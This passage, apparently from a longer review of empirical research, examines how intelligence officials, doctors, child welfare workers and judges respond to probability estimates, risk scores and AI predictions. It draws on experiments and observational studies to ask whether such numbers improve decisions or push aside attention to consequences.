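The overall effect among the 208 officials, −0.10, was not statistically significant, while the effect among the 199 was large. Much of this apparent conflict disappears in the first row, where all three groups saw the same version of the same case and became less supportive by similar amounts. Officials who saw other cases and other odds showed no consistent change.

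Percentages did not consistently increase support for acting in any group, and they made people more willing to wait. These results do not fit the fear that numbers embolden leaders. Confusion is unlikely to explain the caution, because people who saw percentages were slightly, though not significantly, more confident in their ability to evaluate the uncertainty. The participants made hypothetical choices alone, without a president's pressure or colleagues. Even so, this is more direct evidence than the intelligence agencies had when they rejected percentages.

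### Why the numbers made people cautious

Friedman and colleagues say they don't know whether the extra caution came from thinking harder about the risks or from a dislike of basing decisions on numbers. The two formats may also have given people different beliefs about the odds. The researchers converted words into percentages by dividing the scale into seven equal parts and using a figure near the middle of each, but people don't usually understand the words that way. For their second experiment, the researchers cite an earlier review by Frederick Mosteller and Cleo Youtz of what people typically take such words to mean. The last column here uses that review's figures.

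| Estimate in the neutral hostage case | Word | Percentage shown | Typical interpretation of the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hostages are in the compound | Likely | 65% | 69% |
| If so, soldiers can rescue them alive | Very likely | 80% | 85% |
| American soldiers are wounded or killed | Even chance | 50% | 50% |
| Civilians are wounded or killed | Unlikely | 35% | 16% |

Participants who saw percentages could multiply 0.65 by 0.80 to get a 52% chance of rescuing the hostages. Participants who saw words and interpreted them in the typical way would get a 59% chance, with less than half the risk to civilians that the percentages gave. They may therefore have thought they were considering a better plan. A line showing the seven terms in order might have corrected some of this difference, but the experiment didn't measure perceived risk, so nobody knows how much.

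If perceived risk explains the result, the numbers gave people better information about what the analysts had estimated without changing people's decision function. If it doesn't, substitution is still possible, because a person who decides by likelihood alone can become more cautious. Someone who sees a 52% chance might think that is too low for a military operation and reject the rescue without considering that the captors may kill the hostages anyway.

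The experiment can't settle the substitution claim, because it varied the probabilities within each case but not the consequences, such as the number of hostages. The consequences did differ between the three cases, but so did the probabilities and almost everything else.

The results offer a rough check on whether percentages made likelihood more influential. If they had, the gap in support between the optimistic and pessimistic versions should have grown. Based on the averages Friedman and colleagues report across all three cases, it grew by about 0.2 points among online respondents and less than 0.1 among the officials, both small changes on a seven-point scale. The main effect was a general reduction in support, which was largest when the odds were middling. In Green and Chen's bail experiment, by contrast, people who saw a score responded more strongly to differences in perceived risk.

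### When officials produce the numbers

In the second experiment, the 208 officials and the remaining online respondents estimated probabilities themselves for 35 questions, most of them factual ("what are the chances that Russia's economy grew in 2014?") and five about the future. Half used percentages and half used the seven standard terms. To score both groups fairly, the researchers replaced each term with the average percentage that people gave in the range it covered, and rounded the percentages in the same way.

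Using percentages instead of words made the estimates less accurate because it led to overconfidence. Brier scores, which are higher for less accurate estimates, were 14% higher among officials who used percentages and 11% higher among online respondents who did. Officials' percentages were on average 26 points from 50%, compared with 19 points for estimates in words, and their more extreme estimates were often wrong.

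The weakest forecasters accounted for much of this gap. Without the worst quarter of each group, it fell to 5% for officials and 3% for online respondents, and better-than-average participants showed no significant difference. The gap also depends on what the words meant to the people who chose them. When the researchers used Mosteller and Youtz's figures for the words instead, it was 6% for officials and 4% for online respondents. Percentages may therefore make overconfidence somewhat worse, but they should do little harm to a good analyst's estimates.

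A much larger study shows that overconfidence is widespread. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) analysed about 63,000 estimates by 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. Statements that the officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true about 57% of the time. Those estimates have an average Brier score of 0.57 × 0.1² + 0.43 × 0.9², or about 0.35 (lower is better), while answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. Over two-thirds of the officials would have scored better by answering 50% every time. The statements they thought more likely were true more often, so they had some knowledge, but their overconfidence cancelled out its benefit.

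Officials in this study were overconfident even when they used words instead of numbers. Statements they called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time, and Friedman concludes that the choice between words and numbers made no meaningful difference to his main findings. This is in some tension with the earlier experiment, but the two results are compatible if officials are very overconfident in either format and percentages make them slightly more so.

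The officials also tended to overestimate the chance that whichever statement they were given was true. Half of them might estimate the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, while the others estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more. The two average estimates should add up to 100%, but across 280 such questions they added up to 110%. Friedman connects this with the American search for nuclear weapons in Iraq in 2002, when analysts concluded that imported aluminium tubes were for enriching uranium, but they were for conventional rockets. Estimating the chance of each possible use, instead of asking only about nuclear weapons, might have reduced the error.

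Even a very short warning improved officials' scores. Some officials, chosen at random, spent an average of two minutes reading that earlier participants had been overconfident and that almost all would have scored better with less certainty. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others, and 91% of the improvement came from greater caution. They still did worse on average than they would have by always answering 50%. Each official took only one survey, so the study can't show whether the effect lasts.

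These were quick answers to survey questions, and careful work may be better. Friedman cites a study in which David Mandel and Alan Barnes found that 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian intelligence unit were underconfident on the whole. Two smaller studies of American estimates found overconfidence in at least some areas.

The officials' overconfidence matters mainly as a baseline for judging an AI advisor. Suppose a raid is worth launching only if the target is at least 75% likely to be present. Officials who put the chance at 90% when the target is present 57% of the time will approve raids they should refuse, even if they weigh the consequences perfectly. A calibrated system that estimated 57% would prevent those raids by correcting the officials' beliefs. That benefit could outweigh the harm if officials also paid somewhat less attention to the consequences.

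### Tests of better scales

If agencies keep using words to express probability, they can at least define them with numerical ranges that match how readers already interpret them. Emily Ho, David Budescu and colleagues proposed this in 2015. They derived ranges from people's own interpretations of the terms, and readers' understanding matched these ranges better than the official ones in both climate science and intelligence analysis.

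Another approach is to print the numbers beside the words. In 2019, Bonnie Wintle and colleagues tested this with 924 people and the terms in Directive 203. People's interpretations matched the official range 32% of the time without any guidance, and 66% of the time when the text gave the range in brackets, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". A table that readers could open in a new window and a note that appeared under the mouse pointer made little difference, perhaps because few people looked at them.

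Both studies measured what people thought the words meant, not what they decided. A better scale would make it easier to test the substitution claim, because people who read words and people who read numbers would start with similar beliefs about the risk, which they did not in the hostage experiment.

### AI-generated probabilities in intelligence work

Language models could give analysts probabilities on almost any question, but there is little public evidence about how this affects intelligence work. A commentary in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, suggests that analysts ask a model with access to the same reports how likely an event is, and then compare the answer with their own. This is sensible because analysts form their own view first, so the model's number can't anchor their estimate. The commentary doesn't test the method and gives only one example, in which its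 author asked ChatGPT about a peace deal between Russia and Ukraine and received the answer "Possible (30–50%)", on a scale the author had proposed. That scale uses "possible" differently from Kent, who wanted to reserve the word for events whose odds nobody could estimate.

A model that states probabilities in words could cause the same kind of misunderstanding as in 1951. In 2024, Zhisheng Tang and colleagues compared the percentages that several language models attached to estimative words with those that people gave. The models, which are now old, gave percentages similar to people's for some words but not others. An agency can avoid the problem by asking the model for a percentage.

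No published experiment appears to have given intelligence officials an AI's probability and recorded what they decided. AI systems now match superforecasters on public benchmarks, but many of the benchmark questions came with a market price, and the organisers could check every answer. Intelligence agencies often ask about a foreign leader's private intentions, where the evidence may include deliberate deception and the truth may stay hidden for decades. The Defense Intelligence Agency's trial in the 1970s suffered partly because nobody consistently checked its percentages against events. If an agency adopted AI forecasts without such checks, its officials couldn't know whether to trust them.

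## Clinical trials and experiments: what happens when doctors are given probabilities

Hospitals usually learn what happened to their patients, so they can check probabilities against outcomes more easily than intelligence agencies can. They can also run randomised trials of how doctors use them. A large trial of this kind at five American teaching hospitals in the early 1990s found no benefit.

### SUPPORT

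The trial was part of SUPPORT, the Study to Understand Prognoses and Preferences for Outcomes and Risks of Treatments. *A controlled trial to improve care for seriously ill hospitalized patients* (Connors, Dawson and colleagues, 1995) describes two years of observation followed by a two-year trial, with 9,105 patients in all. Each had at least one of nine life-threatening diagnoses, and 47% died within six months.

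During the observation phase, only 47% of physicians knew when their patients preferred to avoid cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), an attempt to restart the heart. Doctors wrote nearly half of the do-not-resuscitate orders within two days of the patient's death, and 38% of the patients who died had spent at least ten days in intensive care.

In the trial, the researchers randomly assigned groups of doctors, divided by specialty, to the intervention (2,652 patients) or to usual care (2,152 patients). Doctors in the intervention group received each patient's computed chance of survival for every day up to six months, along with estimates of the outcome of CPR and of disability after two months. A trained nurse also talked with patients, families and staff about the prognosis, pain and the patient's wishes.

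| Outcome | Adjusted ratio, intervention to control | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Do-not-resuscitate orders (whether and when) | 1.02 | 0.90–1.15 |
| Doctors' knowledge that a patient did not want resuscitation | 1.22 | 0.99–1.49 |
| Days in intensive care, on a ventilator or in a coma before death | 0.97 | 0.87–1.07 |
| Reported pain | 1.15 | 1.00–1.33 |
| Use of hospital resources | 1.05 | 0.99–1.12 |

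A ratio of 1 means no difference, and every interval includes 1. The share of patients who discussed their preferences about CPR also hardly differed, at 37% in the control group and 40% in the intervention group.

The model's survival estimates were about as good as the doctors' own. *The SUPPORT Prognostic Model* (Knaus, Harrell and colleagues, 1995) reports that the model's discrimination was 0.78 on the trial's patients, where 0.5 is guessing. The doctors' estimates discriminated equally well but were slightly less well calibrated. Combining the two raised discrimination to 0.82, so a doctor could usually learn only a little from the model.

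This similarity makes the trial more useful for testing the substitution claim, because better information could not have explained a large change in treatment. No large change appeared, but substitution could still have occurred without affecting the averages if doctors who paid less attention to patients' wishes treated some patients too aggressively and others not aggressively enough.

The nurses' reports of what patients wanted should have made substitution less likely, but they often arrived late. Murphy, Kreling and colleagues (2000), in *Description of the SUPPORT Intervention*, report that 83% of the prognostic reports reached the medical team on time, on the third day. Patients' own accounts of their preferences were unavailable in 56% of cases in the first week, and only 39% of the rest arrived on time, or about one in six of all cases. Of the reports from relatives and other surrogates,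 72% arrived on time. Doctors were therefore much more likely to have a probability on time than a statement from the patient, and AI advisors could create the same imbalance.

Critics offered many explanations for the trial's failure. In *Ineffectiveness of the SUPPORT Intervention*, Lynn, DeVries and colleagues (2000) sorted these explanations into 11 categories. Some critics thought that doctors could ignore the nurses too easily, that the information was hard to use, or that the intervention began too late in the illness. Others thought usual care was not seriously flawed. Lynn and colleagues examined ten of the categories and found each inadequate. Some of these researchers had helped run the trial, so they weren't neutral judges.

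The remaining explanation is that the researchers were wrong to expect better decisions about individual patients to improve care. In *Rethinking Fundamental Assumptions*, Lynn, Arkes and colleagues (2000) suggest that routine practice and social expectations strongly influence what happens to dying patients, and that hospitals might achieve more by changing their routines or financial incentives. If so, the probabilities may have had little effect because doctors often followed a routine instead of making a deliberate decision that the probabilities could inform.

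### Surgeons with a risk calculator

SUPPORT's main outcomes don't show whether the estimates changed what doctors believed. Sacks and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of a Risk Calculator on Risk Perception and Surgical Decision Making*, measured both beliefs and decisions. They gave 779 surgeons four written cases in which the best treatment was uncertain. About half, chosen at random, also saw a risk calculator's estimates. All of them judged the chance of serious complications or death, with and without an operation, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend operating.

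| Case | Calculator's figure for surgery | Average estimate, calculator hidden | Average estimate, calculator shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mesenteric ischaemia (poor blood supply to the gut) | 25% | 64.6% | 43.7% |
| Gastrointestinal bleeding | 38% | 53.4% | 47.7% |
| Small bowel obstruction | 14% | 17.5% | 13.6% |
| Appendicitis | 5% | 24.4% | 13.4% |

Surgeons who saw the calculator thought surgery was less risky than the control group did in all four cases. In the two cases with the largest gaps between the control group's average estimate and the calculator's, their average was a little over halfway from the control group's to the calculator's. Because the patients were fictional, the experiment couldn't test whether the calculator was calibrated for them.

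The surgeons' decisions did not follow their estimates. A lower operative risk is a reason to operate, but the average readiness to operate was 3.7 in both groups. Perceived risks and benefits do seem to matter. In the companion study, *Surgeon perception of risk and benefit in the decision to operate* (2016), differences in these perceptions explained 39% of the variation in decisions. Surgeons were considerably more likely to operate if they thought it was dangerous not to, and they must judge that danger themselves when a calculator estimates only the risk of surgery.

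The surgeons may also have reported the calculator's number without fully believing it. Seeing the percentage may have influenced their estimates more than their decisions, as in Green and Chen's loan experiment.

In the simple model of Green and Chen's bail experiment, a reduction of about 30% in the spread of risk estimates was enough to explain why decisions became more responsive to average perceived risk, even with everyone's threshold unchanged. The surgeons' estimates suggest that a reduction of that size is realistic, although surgery and bail are different tasks. Seeing the calculator reduced the spread of the surgeons' estimates by 28% to 30% in three of the four cases, and by 13% in the other.

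Urologists responded much as the surgeons did. *The effect of visual and numeric risk information on surgeon behavior* describes a randomised experiment with a visual display of risk that a panel of urologists helped design. The written cases included prostate cancers of different severity. *Gist overrides numeric risk perception in surgical decision-making* reports that the visual and numerical information reduced variation in the surgeons' risk estimates but not in their recommendations.

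The paper's title attributes this to gist, the general meaning a person takes from information, such as "this operation is dangerous". A gist can include both how likely a complication is and how bad it would be, so surgeons who decide by gist may still have considered the consequences, even if a more accurate percentage doesn't affect their decisions.

### Influenza by telephone

*The impact of a rapid home test on telehealth decision-making for influenza* (Cai, Ebell and colleagues, 2022) showed a clearer link between probabilities and decisions. The study gave each of 202 American clinicians, mostly family physicians, three short cases to manage remotely, all about a 35-year-old woman who had been ill for 24 hours. The clinicians estimated her chance of having influenza, then chose whether to recommend rest and symptom relief at home, ask her to come to the office, or start influenza treatment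 over the phone.

The clinicians then saw the probability that a prediction rule gave based on the patient's symptoms, along with a home test result and the probability updated for that result. For a patient with a cough and chills, for example, a positive test raised the probability from 15% to 71%.

Clinicians changed 295 of their 570 decisions (51.7%) after seeing this information.

| Decision | Before | After |
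|---|---|---|
| Treat symptoms at home | 41% | 44% |
| Ask the patient to come in | 41% | 20% |
| Start influenza treatment | 18% | 36% |

The study can't show how much of this change came from the probability itself, because the clinicians also learned a test result and no comparison group saw that result without the probability.

Only 23% of their initial estimates were close to the prediction rule's figure, which the researchers defined as within a quarter of it, so an estimate between 15% and 25% counted as close to 20%. Another 56% were too high and 21% too low. The prediction rule had passed an earlier validation, but Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the updated probabilities might still have been systematically wrong.

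The probabilities at which clinicians chose to act hardly changed after they saw the new information about the patient. Beforehand, they wanted to examine the patient once the chance of influenza reached about 24%, and to treat without an examination at about 63%. Afterwards, the thresholds were 26% and 59%.

Better information would produce this result, although the finding depends on some assumptions. Cai and colleagues calculated the first pair of thresholds from clinicians' own estimates and the second pair from the displayed probabilities, which assumes that clinicians believed the probabilities they saw. Decisions can also become more sensitive to probabilities on either side of a threshold without the threshold moving, as happened in the bail experiment.

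The thresholds also don't explain every change. When the clinician's first estimate and the updated probability fell on opposite sides of a threshold, clinicians changed 62% of their decisions. They still changed 31% when both figures implied the same action. Some clinicians' thresholds probably differed from the average, and others may have reacted more to the word "positive" or "negative" than to the percentage.

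Some evidence suggests that clinicians considered how much inconvenience their actions would cause. In an earlier study that used the same method, clinicians who could do a rapid test during an office visit began testing at a probability of 5%. In the telephone cases, getting more information required a separate visit, and the threshold was much higher, even after clinicians saw the calculated probability. The two studies involved different clinicians, and some in the later one answered during the COVID-19 pandemic. Even so, one would expect a higher threshold if clinicians allowed for the inconvenience of a visit.

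### Radiologists with AI predictions

Doctors can also make mistakes when they combine an AI's probability with their own judgment. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, August 2026 version) tested how professional radiologists used AI predictions and contextual information that the AI did not have. The contextual information improved the radiologists' performance, but on average the AI predictions did not.

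Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with someone who follows Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Such a person could benefit even from a poorly calibrated AI by learning how often its predictions had come true. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and wrongly treated them as independent of the radiologists' own information.

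Suppose a radiologist estimates from a scan that the chance of disease is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI then gives a result that is four times as common in patients with the disease as in patients without it. If that result is based on evidence the radiologist hasn't considered, the odds rise to 4 to 4, or 50%. But if it is based on the same shadow that the radiologist responded to, the 20% already reflects part of the evidence, and the result might only double the odds to 2 to 4, or 33%.

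| How the radiologist uses the AI's result | Estimate if both saw the same shadow | Estimate if the AI saw something new |
|---|---|---|
| Follows Bayes' rule | 33% | 50% |
| Treats the evidence as independent, with full weight | 50% | 50% |
| Treats the evidence as independent, with half weight | 33% | 33% |

Half weight here means the radiologist doubles the odds instead of quadrupling them. In this invented example, the two mistakes cancel when the AI and the radiologist saw the same shadow, but not when the AI has found something the radiologist missed, which is when its help is most valuable.

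Both mistakes affect the probability that the radiologist believes before deciding what to do, so neither is substitution. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, a hospital should usually give a case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance.

*Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (2025) reports that radiologists also persistently made too little use of AI when diagnosing prostate cancer from MRI scans. But doctors can rely on an AI too much when it is wrong. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports a study in which radiologists read 60 mammograms, including 14 where the AI gave a false negative and 14 with a false positive. In the false-negative cases, radiologists without AI had 32% higher sensitivity than those with it. The researchers chose a set in which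 the AI was wrong nearly half the time, so the result doesn't show how often it would mislead radiologists in ordinary practice.

These experiments mostly measure whether doctors interpret an image correctly, so they don't test the substitution claim.

### Mortality predictions as a prompt to talk

The University of Pennsylvania's health system used an algorithm to estimate each cancer patient's chance of dying within 180 days. It used these estimates to remind clinicians to have serious illness conversations, in which they discuss what patients understand about their prognosis and what matters most to them.

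The algorithm distinguished well between patients at higher and lower risk, and *Trajectories of mortality risk among patients with cancer and associated end-of-life utilization* reports its discrimination as 0.89. *Machine Learning Approaches to Predict 6-Month Mortality Among Patients With Cancer* (Parikh, Manz and colleagues, 2019), an earlier study of 26,525 patients, found that clinicians considered most of the patients the algorithm identified as high-risk to be suitable for such a conversation.

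Manz, Parikh and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians*, tested the prompts with 78 clinicians and 14,607 patients at nine cancer clinics. Groups of clinics switched from usual care to the new system at four-week intervals, in random order. Each week, clinicians received an email that showed how many conversations they had held compared with their colleagues and linked to a list of up to six high-risk patients they would soon see. On the morning of each appointment, a text message reminded them to consider a conversation, unless they had opted out or had held one recently.

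The list included patients with a predicted risk of at least 10% and described them as people who might benefit from a conversation. It also showed any earlier conversations and a box for opting out of reminders. Manz and colleagues don't list the predicted percentage among what clinicians saw.

Conversations took place at 3.6% of visits with high-risk patients under usual care and 15.2% with the new system. They also became more common among other patients, perhaps because clinicians had become used to thinking about mortality. The researchers counted only conversations that clinicians recorded in a special template, so some of the increase could reflect better record-keeping.

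Manz, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations*, found that the increase lasted. After 40 weeks, the conversation rate for visits with high-risk patients was 13.5% with the new system and 3.4% under usual care. By the end of follow-up, 35.2% of the high-risk patients had died, compared with 3.4% of the others. The median predicted risk at high-risk visits in the first 16 weeks was also about 35%. This similarity is a rough sign that the predictions were well calibrated, but the follow-up periods varied and didn't match the forecast's 180-day window.

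Among patients who died, the share who received chemotherapy or a similar drug treatment in their last 14 days fell from 10.4% to 7.5%. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the odds fell by about 30% in the raw figures but by 75% after adjustment for clinic, time period and other parts of the design, and only 24 patients in the usual-care group had received such treatment. Among patients whom the algorithm had classified as high-risk, the share fell from 8.3% to 7.2%, which was not quite statistically significant. Hospice use, intensive care use and deaths in hospital did not change significantly.

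SUPPORT and the Pennsylvania trial both used mortality predictions to try to improve care near the end of life, but only the Pennsylvania trial made conversations more common. This is possibly because its clinicians were reminded to have a conversation at a specific appointment, while SUPPORT's doctors had to work out what to do with a survival estimate. The trials also differed in many other ways. SUPPORT's patients were in hospital with life-threatening illnesses, while the Pennsylvania trial took place in outpatient clinics about 25 years later.

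The trial tested the prediction together with reminders and comparisons with colleagues, so the prediction may have mattered less than the other two. A later trial, *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer*, tried to separate some of these effects in 4,450 high-risk patients. According to *Proceedings of the 16th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination* (2024), clinicians in every group received messages identifying high-risk patients. Some clinicians also received comparisons with their colleagues, and some patients received a short questionnaire to prepare them for the conversation. The two additions together led to a marginal improvement. Because every group had the predictions, the trial can't show how much they contributed.

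### Ignored numbers, better information or substitution

The SUPPORT results best fit the explanation that doctors ignored the numbers, although doctors whose beliefs were already close to those numbers would also have had little reason to change what they did. The surgeons took the calculator's results into account when estimating risk, but apparently not when deciding whether to operate. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study used the AI's predictions but gave them too little weight.

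Better information best explains the influenza decisions, because clinicians changed what they did for many patients while their average thresholds stayed almost the same. That information included the test result, so this is not evidence that a probability alone would have had the same effect. The Pennsylvania trial doesn't fit any of these explanations well, because it changed what clinicians did by prompting them to have a conversation, and they could respond to the prompt without using a probability.

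None of these results suggests substitution, but none of the studies was well suited to detecting it. In SUPPORT, substitution would have meant that doctors given survival estimates paid less attention to patients' wishes than other doctors did when deciding how to treat patients with the same prognosis. The closest outcome was doctors' knowledge of which patients did not want resuscitation, and it was slightly better among doctors who received the estimates. But the nurses had been telling those doctors about patients' wishes, so this doesn't show what the estimates would have done on their own.

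## Observation of risk scores in hospitals, courts and child welfare

Many participants in the experiments decided about fictional patients or defendants, so bad choices harmed nobody. Records from hospitals, courts and child welfare agencies cover real decisions by trained people who may use the same score for years. These records are therefore the most likely to show whether people gradually learn to use a score well or stop considering other information.

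These records rarely include what the decision-maker believed the risk to be. Usually every decision-maker had access to the score, so there is no comparable group that decided without it. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the records also don't show whether a recommendation affected the decision. Suppose a system recommends a blood thinner for a patient with a 12% risk of a clot, and the records show that the patient never received one. The doctor may not have looked at the recommendation, may have rejected it, or may have prescribed a drug that the patient refused. If the patient did receive the drug, the doctor might have prescribed it without the recommendation.

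### A heart-attack score that did not predict treatment

Cardiologists at a coronary care unit in Brazil had to calculate the GRACE score, which uses eight facts about a patient to predict death. *Behavioral Influence of Known Prognostic Markers on the Cardiologist's Decision* (Carvalhal, de Souza and colleagues, 2019) followed 570 patients there with a type of heart attack or threatened heart attack that doctors can treat more or less aggressively. Under the invasive strategy, patients went straight to an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries, then had a procedure to restore blood flow if they needed one. The others had the X-ray examination only if a simpler test was positive or they became unstable.

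The score predicted deaths in hospital very well, with a discrimination of 0.87, but it predicted who received invasive treatment no better than guessing, with a discrimination of 0.51.

| Average or share | Invasive (394 patients) | Selective (176 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| GRACE score | 118 | 116 |
| Positive troponin test (a sign of heart damage) | 63% | 39% |
| ST depression (a warning sign on a heart tracing) | 24% | 14% |
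| Age | 66 | 69 |
| Haemoglobin (g/dl) | 13.4 | 12.7 |
| Bleeding-risk score | 38 | 41 |

Carvalhal and colleagues think the doctors were reacting to single alarming findings, such as a positive troponin test, rather than to the combined risk. They accept that doctors should sometimes overrule the score for an individual patient, but argue that they shouldn't do so often enough to erase the difference between the groups.

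It could, though, if the doctors were weighing benefit against harm. Older age raises the GRACE score and can also make a procedure more dangerous. Suppose the procedure would prevent one death per 100 patients at either age 60 or age 85, but would cause 0.2 deaths per 100 patients aged 60 and 1.5 per 100 aged 85. A doctor who weighed these figures would treat the 60-year-olds but not the 85-year-olds, even though the older patients had much higher scores.

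The table partly supports this explanation, because patients who were older, had less haemoglobin or were more likely to bleed received less invasive treatment. The differences are small, however, and age and bleeding risk were no longer statistically significant once the researchers considered all the factors together. Doctors may have weighed these factors to some extent and also paid little attention to the score. Neither habit looks like substitution, because doctors who decided by likelihood alone would have treated patients with high scores more aggressively. But GRACE gives a score in points, and a percentage might have influenced the doctors more.

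### Where doctors draw the line for blood clots

Guidelines tell doctors to give drugs that prevent clots only to hospital patients at "high risk". According to *What Constitutes High Risk for Venous Thromboembolism?* (Mittman, Hu and colleagues, 2024), none of the main American and international guidelines defines that term with a probability. The researchers compared five ways to choose a probability, using a survey of 214 physicians and the records of 41,036 patients at ten Cleveland Clinic hospitals. One approach produced two figures, depending on whether the researchers counted the cost of the drug, and the survey also produced two.

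| Way of setting the cut-off | Cut-off | Patients at high risk |
|---|---|---|
| Decision analysis: the drug does more good than harm | 0.3% | 75% |
| Decision analysis: the drug is also worth its cost | 1.0% | 7% |
| Best balance of the risk model's hits and false alarms | 0.52% | 31% |
| Typical risk at the cut-off of an older points score | 0.52% | 31% |
| Physicians' answers about what counts as high risk | 5% | Under 0.5% |
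| Physicians' answers about how many patients to treat | 5.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Physicians' behaviour | 0.55% | 29% |

The 5.4% comes from asking physicians how many patients they would treat to prevent one clot. The median answer was 50. Because the drug prevents about 37% of clots, treating 50 patients prevents one clot if 2.7 of them would otherwise have had one, which is a risk of 5.4%. The two survey questions produced almost the same median threshold, but a physician's answer to one did not predict their answer to the other (correlation −0.05), so many physicians probably had no fixed threshold in mind.

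Mittman and colleagues calculated the cut-off implied by physicians' behaviour as the predicted risk at which half the patients received the drug. It was 0.55%, about a ninth of the 5% physicians had stated. By the threshold formula, the stated cut-off implies a benefit-to-harm ratio of 19, and the cut-off from behaviour implies a ratio of about 180.

A doctor who considered only how likely a clot was would hardly ever prescribe the drug at a risk of 0.55%. These doctors evidently gave great weight to the harm of a clot, or followed a hospital routine that reflected it. Mittman and colleagues mention decades of quality measures that favoured prevention.

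The risk calculator seems to have made doctors more selective. They were supposed to use it before prescribing, but some skipped it. Their patients received the drug 76% of the time, compared with 48% for patients whose doctors used it. The difference might reflect better information, if doctors had been overestimating the risk, or substitution, if a figure such as 0.4% made a clot seem too unlikely to worry about. The calculator also labelled patients above 0.75% as high-risk, so some doctors may have followed the label. And the doctors who skipped the calculator may have prescribed more freely anyway.

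Measuring what the doctors believed would help to separate these explanations, but studies that infer thresholds from behaviour usually don't measure beliefs. Boland and Lehmann (2010), in *A new method for determining physician decision thresholds using empiric, uncertain recommendations*, treat this as an advantage, because doctors are poor at estimating risk. They asked glaucoma specialists whether they would treat 50 simulated patients, then compared the answers with the risks calculated by an equation. The specialists' thresholds averaged a 23% chance of glaucoma within five years and varied widely. However, a specialist who wants to treat at 20%, but believes every risk is twice its true value, will appear to have a threshold of 10%. The method can't distinguish that mistake from a greater fear of glaucoma.

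### What caseworkers said about the scores

Transcripts come closer to showing what people were thinking. In Douglas County, Colorado, small teams of child welfare workers meet to decide whether to investigate each report of abuse or neglect. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed recordings of 41 meetings covering 207 reports. The county had randomly chosen which teams could see a new risk score.

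The score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted whether the authorities would remove a child from home within two years. It used records of the family's past but not the new report. Teams discussed the family's history and the new report, and looked at the score only after reaching an initial view.

When an extreme score matched the team's own view, the team accepted it and moved on. One worker said, "If your decision is supported, and it's not the opposite [...] you're good". The teams found scores near the middle unhelpful. One worker called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another called middling scores useless.

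That reaction does not make sense, because the scale ranks children by risk and a middling score does not mean an even chance of harm. A score below 9 meant less than a 5% chance of removal, and even a score of 20 meant only a 35% chance. If an investigation is worthwhile whenever the chance is somewhat above 5%, the decision threshold lies among the scores that the workers disregarded. The screen showed the percentage for every score, but Eiermann and colleagues found no team in the transcripts that discussed these percentages or used them to set a threshold.

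When a score contradicted the team's view, child welfare workers usually explained it away. They said it relied too much on a family's history, exaggerated risk factors such as alcohol, or missed facts they knew. One team dismissed a report despite a score of 19 because the family's earlier problems were in the past and the agency had already investigated them. Overall, the scores were not significantly associated with the teams' decisions.

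Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a score, and both scores were high. In one case, a score of 16 led a worker to return to some cuts on a child that the team couldn't rule out as signs of abuse. In the other, a report alleging sexual abuse scored 20. The team had set it aside because the agency already had an open case on the child, but a worker said somebody needed to talk to the family, and the team alerted the colleagues handling that case.

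If the substitution claim is right, people should talk less about consequences after seeing an extreme score. Eiermann and colleagues didn't measure this, and their examples are mixed. An extreme score that confirmed a decision ended the conversation, but the team had already discussed the case. In the two decisions that changed, a high score made people talk more about what they might have missed. Workers who rejected a score of 19 in a case of suspected neglect discussed whether the child was getting enough food.

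The random assignment would allow a better test. For reports with similar scores, researchers could count how often teams mentioned the harm of leaving a child in danger or of investigating a family needlessly, and compare teams that saw the score with teams that didn't. Other researchers can't do this with the existing transcripts, because the county's agreement prohibits sharing them and requires that they eventually be destroyed. The score would also be unlikely to displace discussion of these harms unless teams saw it before they began talking.

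A similar score had more influence in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* reports that hotline workers' decisions moved closer to the tool's assessments after the county introduced it in 2016. This may be partly because a supervisor had to approve any decision not to investigate the highest-risk cases. For a time, a technical fault caused the system to display some wrong scores. Workers were less likely to follow the tool in those cases, and they avoided dismissing reports about children whose risk it had underestimated. They were evidently comparing the score with other information. This shows that they judged risk sensibly, but it gives little evidence of how they weighed the consequences.

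### Judges and pretrial scores

American judges have used pretrial risk scores for decades but often disregard them. Kentucky has used some form of algorithm since the 1970s and made it mandatory in 2011, and Virginia adopted one statewide in 2002. Both states hoped to reduce their jail populations. In the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac report that many judges in the two states ignored the recommendations that came with the scores.

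Kentucky's 2011 law also lets researchers separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a prediction. Judges could already see whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. From June 2011, the state advised them not to require money bail, a payment for release from jail, if the risk was low or moderate. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, reasons that this advice added no information about risk, so judges who used it only to predict misconduct should not have changed their decisions.

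Decisions without money bail rose by about 50% among low- and moderate-risk defendants, relative to the change among high-risk defendants. The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which Albright estimates they already did in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the effect of this requirement, Albright attributes a 30–40% rise in cases near the cut-off to the advice itself. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points among defendants with minor charges and no risk factors, whom judges could easily have recognised as low-risk without an algorithm.

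Albright's explanation is that the advice made mistakes less damaging for judges. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the state's recommendation can share the blame. This explanation involves a change in the decision function, with little or no change in perceived risk, and doesn't require substitution. The judges may have weighed the consequences carefully, including those for themselves.

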